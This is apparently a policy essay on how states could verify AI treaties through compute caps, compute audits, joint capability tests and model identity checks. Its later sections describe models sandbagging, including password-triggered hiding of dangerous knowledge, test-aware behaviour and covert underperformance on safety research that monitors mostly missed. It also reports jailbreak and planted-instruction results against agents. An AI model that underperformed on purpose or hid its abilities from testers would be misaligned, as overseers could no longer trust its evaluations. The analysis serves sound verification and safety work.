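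*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) is somewhat reassuring on this point. If dangerous results take a great deal of run-time compute, they may also take a cluster so large that inspectors are already monitoring it. The cost also recurs with every task. A government with one very valuable problem to solve might pay it, but a company with millions of users would find it cheaper to train a better model.

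### Training that looks like ordinary use

Developers train reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, is inference. *ROSE* (2026) proposes borrowing chips that serve customers whenever a developer needs more rollouts. This is practical because the two jobs can use much the same software.

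Reinforcement learning can be hard for an inspector to distinguish from ordinary inference by the traffic between chips. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a small group of machines adjusted the weights and a larger group produced the rollouts, the model outputs used for training. A limit on bandwidth would constrain the small group, but the larger group would look much like a chatbot service.

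According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a company serving customers usually keeps the same model through many requests, while in reinforcement learning the weights often change after every step or group of steps. An inspector who could confirm that a cluster had run the same weights all month would therefore have good evidence that it was not part of a reinforcement learning run. But a developer could save the model's output and train on it later in another building. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers stricter checks, such as frequently wiping the chips' memory or recomputing a model's outputs to confirm them. Its author knew of no prototype strong enough to slow training substantially.

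The blurring also makes total training compute harder to define. Heim and Koessler, writing before the first reasoning models came out, recommended counting only the main training run because later training usually took about 1% as much compute. A recital in the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the generation of synthetic data. A treaty would need something like this broader definition, and inspectors would then have to work out which of the answers generated in a data centre were for customers and which were for training.

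### Weights that anyone can download

A cap on training cannot undo the release of a model's weights. On 4 November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and the gap had grown to 93 days. Companies may have had private models that reached the score sooner, in which case the real lag is longer.

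Other measures also show a lag of months. Epoch AI finds that the lag on its general index has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry finds a longer lag in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Chip controls help little by then, because running a finished model takes few chips. The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, according to Barnett (2026), which fits on a portable drive. A government that deleted all its copies might be unable to prove this to another government. Improving a downloaded model also takes little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, which is less than 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^26.

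A cap can therefore hold back future models, but it cannot reduce capability below that of the models people have already downloaded. If a company released a model with a dangerous new ability, governments could expect about four months, based on the recent average, before anyone could download a comparable model. They would have to agree on a cap and stop the publication of weights within that time.

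### A lower cap and a ban on research

One way to keep a compute cap effective is to set it very low and try to stop the advances that let developers get more capability from the same compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train its equivalent from scratch, though people could keep using existing models.

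The draft would also require any group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their top speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year. Without an inspector present, they could pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days, but they would need about five years to reach the banned level, which is a comfortable margin at today's efficiency.

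The safety margin provided by a fixed compute limit would shrink as algorithms improved. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve after two years what takes 10^26 now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs about sevenfold. They therefore propose prohibiting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification. States would check compliance through intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized runs that the agreement permits for unapproved methods, which could be a sign of forbidden research.

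Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo some of AI's benefits, give up the American lead, impose losses on industry, risk exposing secrets and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they consider superintelligence an extinction risk. A reader who thinks that risk is much lower will probably reject the agreement.

The research ban is also harder to verify than a limit on compute, because a secret cluster needs chips and electricity, while a secret research group may need only a few talented people and a small computer. Barnett (2026) adds that interviewing researchers will be far less useful if AI systems can do the research themselves, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think may happen soon.

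### An audit of what compute is for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes auditing the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable, without limiting the size of training runs. The company would log every job, including who started it, how many chip-hours it took and, for inference, whether the output fed into training. Human reviewers and AI systems would sort the jobs by purpose. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In an illustrative case, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers takes up 51%.

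This handles reinforcement learning better than a training cap does, because rollouts that improve a model count as capabilities work even though they are inference. It also covers the experiments developers use to find better algorithms, although Barnett's catalogue suggests many of these experiments need very little compute.

However, limiting the share of compute used for capabilities work does not limit the amount. Suppose a company made the cut in the example and its stock of compute then tripled, as the world's did in 2025. Using 20% of the new stock would be equivalent to using 60% of the old one, so the company could do nearly as much capabilities work as before. States that wanted a lasting slowdown would have to keep reducing the share or limit the stock as well.

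Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their audit too easy to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate an error of about 6%, even when companies have strong reasons to deceive the auditor. That estimate depends on auditors correctly judging what each piece of work is for. The category they must identify covers compute with "any positive capabilities effects", including safety research that also makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of this category, and misclassification is among the attacks that worry them most. For example, a team might build difficult hacking problems to test whether a model is dangerous, and a colleague could use the same problems to train it.

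They designed the audit for companies and hope the results will appear in financial disclosures, where a false statement carries legal liability. Governments face no comparable penalty for lying to each other. A foreign auditor would also need to see code, datasets and project descriptions to judge the purpose of the work, whereas Shavit's inspectors would learn only whether a training transcript had passed.

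## Testing each other's models

A capability evaluation avoids some of the problems that weaken a compute cap. If an agreement bars models that can plan an attack on a power grid, a model with that ability breaks the rule whether its developer used 10^26 operations or a tenth as many. Distillation and run-time compute are also smaller loopholes, because testers can examine the student model and give it as much run-time compute as a user would have. When a test becomes too easy for new models, governments can write a harder one.

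Several governments already employ people who test AI models. An evaluation is shared when several states accept its method and results, or run it together.

### Joint tests so far

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union founded an international network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. American, British and Singaporean testers led its first trial, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and how often it made up facts that were not in a given text. They found that small differences in method, and in how each team had optimised the model to run, could change the results.

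Singapore led a larger trial in 2025 on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts to see whether the models would refuse harmful requests in ten languages. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and AI graders sometimes disagreed with human graders. A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The institutes focused on how to run such tests because they did not yet think their methods were mature enough to draw many conclusions about the models.

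These trials show that friendly governments can test a model together and find out why their results differ. None of the trials involved a secret model or a developer trying to mislead the testers.

China was not a founding member of the network, but in February 2025 it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Chinese models without Chinese participation, since anyone can download their weights. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted for them to find. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

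The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results as a warning against relying on foreign AI. China is unlikely to accept a competitor's marketing as evidence in a treaty dispute, however good the tests were. It also can't run the same checks on the leading American models, because their developers keep the weights private.

### Who would be tested

Most of the proposals from AI companies would apply to companies rather than rival states. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls for every frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic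 has committed to this unilaterally. Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate next, and then to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation with mandatory testing and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days far too short to matter.

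To enforce a speed limit, inspectors would need more than a capability test. They would have to know when training ended and what every copy of the model did in the following weeks, which is difficult in the same way as auditing what compute is used for. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making AI safe could take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

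OpenAI's plan is more international but less binding. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for compatible international ways of measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. Later in September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed developing common measurements through CAISI and other countries' safety institutes. These would cover how much research AI does inside a company and how severe incidents are. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that OpenAI names institutes in ten countries, but not China. Each government would decide whether to adopt the standards, which would not require approval before a release. The standards could give states a common way to measure AI, but they include no way to check whether a state has reported false measurements.

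OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also exploring a self-regulatory body that would oversee companies, modelled on the one for American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in 2024, Chinese and Western scientists set out red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and helping to design weapons of mass destruction. They also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Later that year, in Venice, they called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. In Shanghai in 2025, they added that red lines should account for both what a system can do and what it tends to do.

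The Institute for Progress similarly recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes work together to build the technical capacity for them. So far, neither recommendation has led either government to commit to testing the other's models.

### Perplexity as a common measure

The most specific proposal for a shared measurement comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggests comparing developers by perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. If a test text has N tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came i-th, then

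log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower number means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a value of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. That corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.99, or about 2.7, so the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

For a treaty, perplexity has some advantages over a compute threshold. It reflects improvements in algorithms and data as well as extra chips, and measuring it doesn't require finding the right prompt or tools. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers it a natural quantity to limit (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

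Mowshowitz also points out perplexity's largest gap, which is that it measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the later training that teaches the model to reason and act. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although they came out almost three years apart. A treaty limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress during that time.

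The scores are also hard to compare between developers. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well overall, with a total loss of 990, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. The formula divides the loss by the number of tokens, so the first model scores 0.99 and the second 1.24. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead would remove that difference, but the parties would still have to choose a text. OpenAI used its own private source code, which a Chinese tester could not check and which probably suits OpenAI's models better than others. If the parties published a test text in advance, a developer could train on it, so the parties would need text that neither side had seen.

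Governments could not determine what a model can do from its score alone, even if the score were measured well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes perplexity as one of several tests that would show when a model had reached a threshold. That seems better than relying on perplexity alone. Inspectors could use a sudden improvement to decide which models to examine, but they would still have to test directly for the dangerous abilities.

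### Proving which model took the test

A state could submit a weak model for testing and keep using a strong one. Giving the weights to the other side's testers could address this, but it would also give a rival what the state most wants to protect.

Confidential computing lets a verifier test a model without seeing its weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that can prove which code it ran. The two sides first agree on the test program. The processor computes a hash of that program and of the encrypted weights, decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the test, and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer put there. The verifier sees only the hash and the score. Later, inspectors can ask for the hash of the model in a working data centre. If the hashes match, the state is using the model it submitted.

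Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that the method slowed most ordinary language-model queries by less than 7%. The harder problem is that the state under inspection may own the processor. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they put a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device let them extract secret keys from sealed environments on recent Intel and AMD chips and undermine Nvidia's protections. It cost less than $1,000, and a government could spend far more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. If both sides guarded the computer throughout the test, neither could attach such a device unnoticed, which is one reason for proposing neutral data centres.

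Cryptographic proofs do not depend on secure hardware. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, runs the test on its own computers, and produces a zero-knowledge proof that those weights gave the answers, without revealing the weights.

The computation needed for a proof depends heavily on the kind of test. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, a thousand short questions would take about 250 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a thousand questions to a model with a trillion weights would take one chip roughly 19,000 hours, or 800 chips a day, which any major power could manage. But a test of an AI agent can run to a million tokens per task. Proving a thousand such tasks on the same model would occupy 100,000 chips for about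 four days, even if longer texts took no more time per token. For now, proofs of this kind suit tests with short answers better than tests of long hacking operations.

Either method ties a score to a specific file, but the score doesn't cover everything the state can do with that file. A developer may fine-tune the model the next day, which changes the hash and requires another test. Combining the test with Shavit's training transcripts would show how the developer produced the weights, but it would also require the chip monitoring that many supporters of evaluations hope to avoid.

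### Drawing out full ability

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a secure network, the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The effort to rule out such explanations is called elicitation.

The test setup can greatly change a model's score. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). A treaty that banned models scoring above 80% would have allowed Astra under the standard setup and prohibited it under the adapted one. The prover knows its own model best but has the least reason to suggest the setup that gives the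 higher score.

Repeating a test helps with bad luck. If a model succeeds in a fraction q of its attempts, the chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − q)^n

After a model fails a task 300 times in a row, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. That may be good enough for a task a criminal can try only once, such as releasing a pathogen, but it is not enough for hacking. A model with a 0.1% success rate would fail all 300 tests about three times out of four, yet an attacker who ran it 10,000 times could expect ten successes. Repeating the test also doesn't correct a poor setup, which may cause the model to fail every time.

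Testers can find more of a model's abilities if the developer gives them enough access to build tools around it, remove its safeguards, let it work for longer, and train it further on the task. The agreement could then set its limit some way below the dangerous level, to allow for abilities they missed. *Mechanisms* warns that the science of evaluation is still young, and that many important properties of AI systems may be impossible to verify even after engineers solve the problems of security and model identity. I think the case for capability limits is weakest here, because even with better hardware, a verifier can't know how much ability its best testers missed.

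### Models that hold back

A model may also perform below its ability, which is called sandbagging. For a treaty, the most worrying kind is sandbagging that the developer designs. In *AI Sandbagging*, Van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password, and the models still performed normally on harmless tests. A government could do the same to any model it submits to foreign inspectors.

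Further training is the most promising answer to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and their colleagues had one team train some models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify them. But training a sandbagging model on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored its full performance. Some models that had not been trained to underperform also improved, so a higher score after training does not prove that anyone cheated.

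That matters less for a capability limit than for an accusation of fraud, because the limit applies to the model's final score. But the testers need a correct demonstration. For the most dangerous tasks, one may not exist, or those who have it may be unwilling to show it to a rival.

Models may also hold back without being told to, perhaps because they recognise a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported signs that such recognition shaped a real choice in 43% of its behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These audits examine how a model chooses to behave, so a model that recognises one may behave better than it would in real use. This is a problem for a treaty that relies on a model's good behaviour. The finding is less relevant to capability tests, in which the model is meant to know it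 should try its best, because recognising such a test does harm only if the model then does worse on purpose.

There is little evidence on how recognition changes a model's behavior. As cheema objects, Anthropic does little to estimate whether recognition made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on some safety research than on matching capabilities research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. The paper does not show that Astra hides dangerous abilities when tested for them. But the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and a test that asks a model to help make a nerve agent might raise similar doubts. An inspector might then record a low score for a model that could do the work.

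Testers can look for these cases by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Training the model on the task should still help, as it did in the contest, but nobody has shown that this works on a frontier model that underperforms for reasons of its own.

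### Models that nobody submits

All these methods require inspectors to already have the model. Better tests will not find a model that a company or an army uses only internally, and states would have the strongest reason to hide the systems the agreement was meant to limit.

Embedded evaluators could learn more than a testing centre does, including what researchers are training, which model staff use every day, and whether it matches the one the company submitted. Amodei's proposal would probably work well for American companies, which answer to American courts. Extending it to a rival state would mean letting Chinese evaluators work inside OpenAI and Americans inside a Chinese laboratory. Such access would reveal research methods and security arrangements as well as whether a laboratory was complying, and neither side could be sure it had seen every laboratory.

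Whistleblowers and interviews could reveal a project that inspectors did not know about. *Mechanisms* rates them likely to be effective because they have strong precedents and can support many kinds of claim. But they are least dependable in a small military programme, where few people know the secret and the penalty for revealing it is severe.

States could also agree to treat any model found outside the testing system as a violation, whatever its score. Inspectors would then need to prove only that the model exists, not that it is dangerous. To find it, they would have to look for the chips that trained it or now run it. A capability agreement would therefore need at least some compute monitoring, though the monitoring could be less strict than under a compute cap if inspectors only had to find models large enough to need testing.
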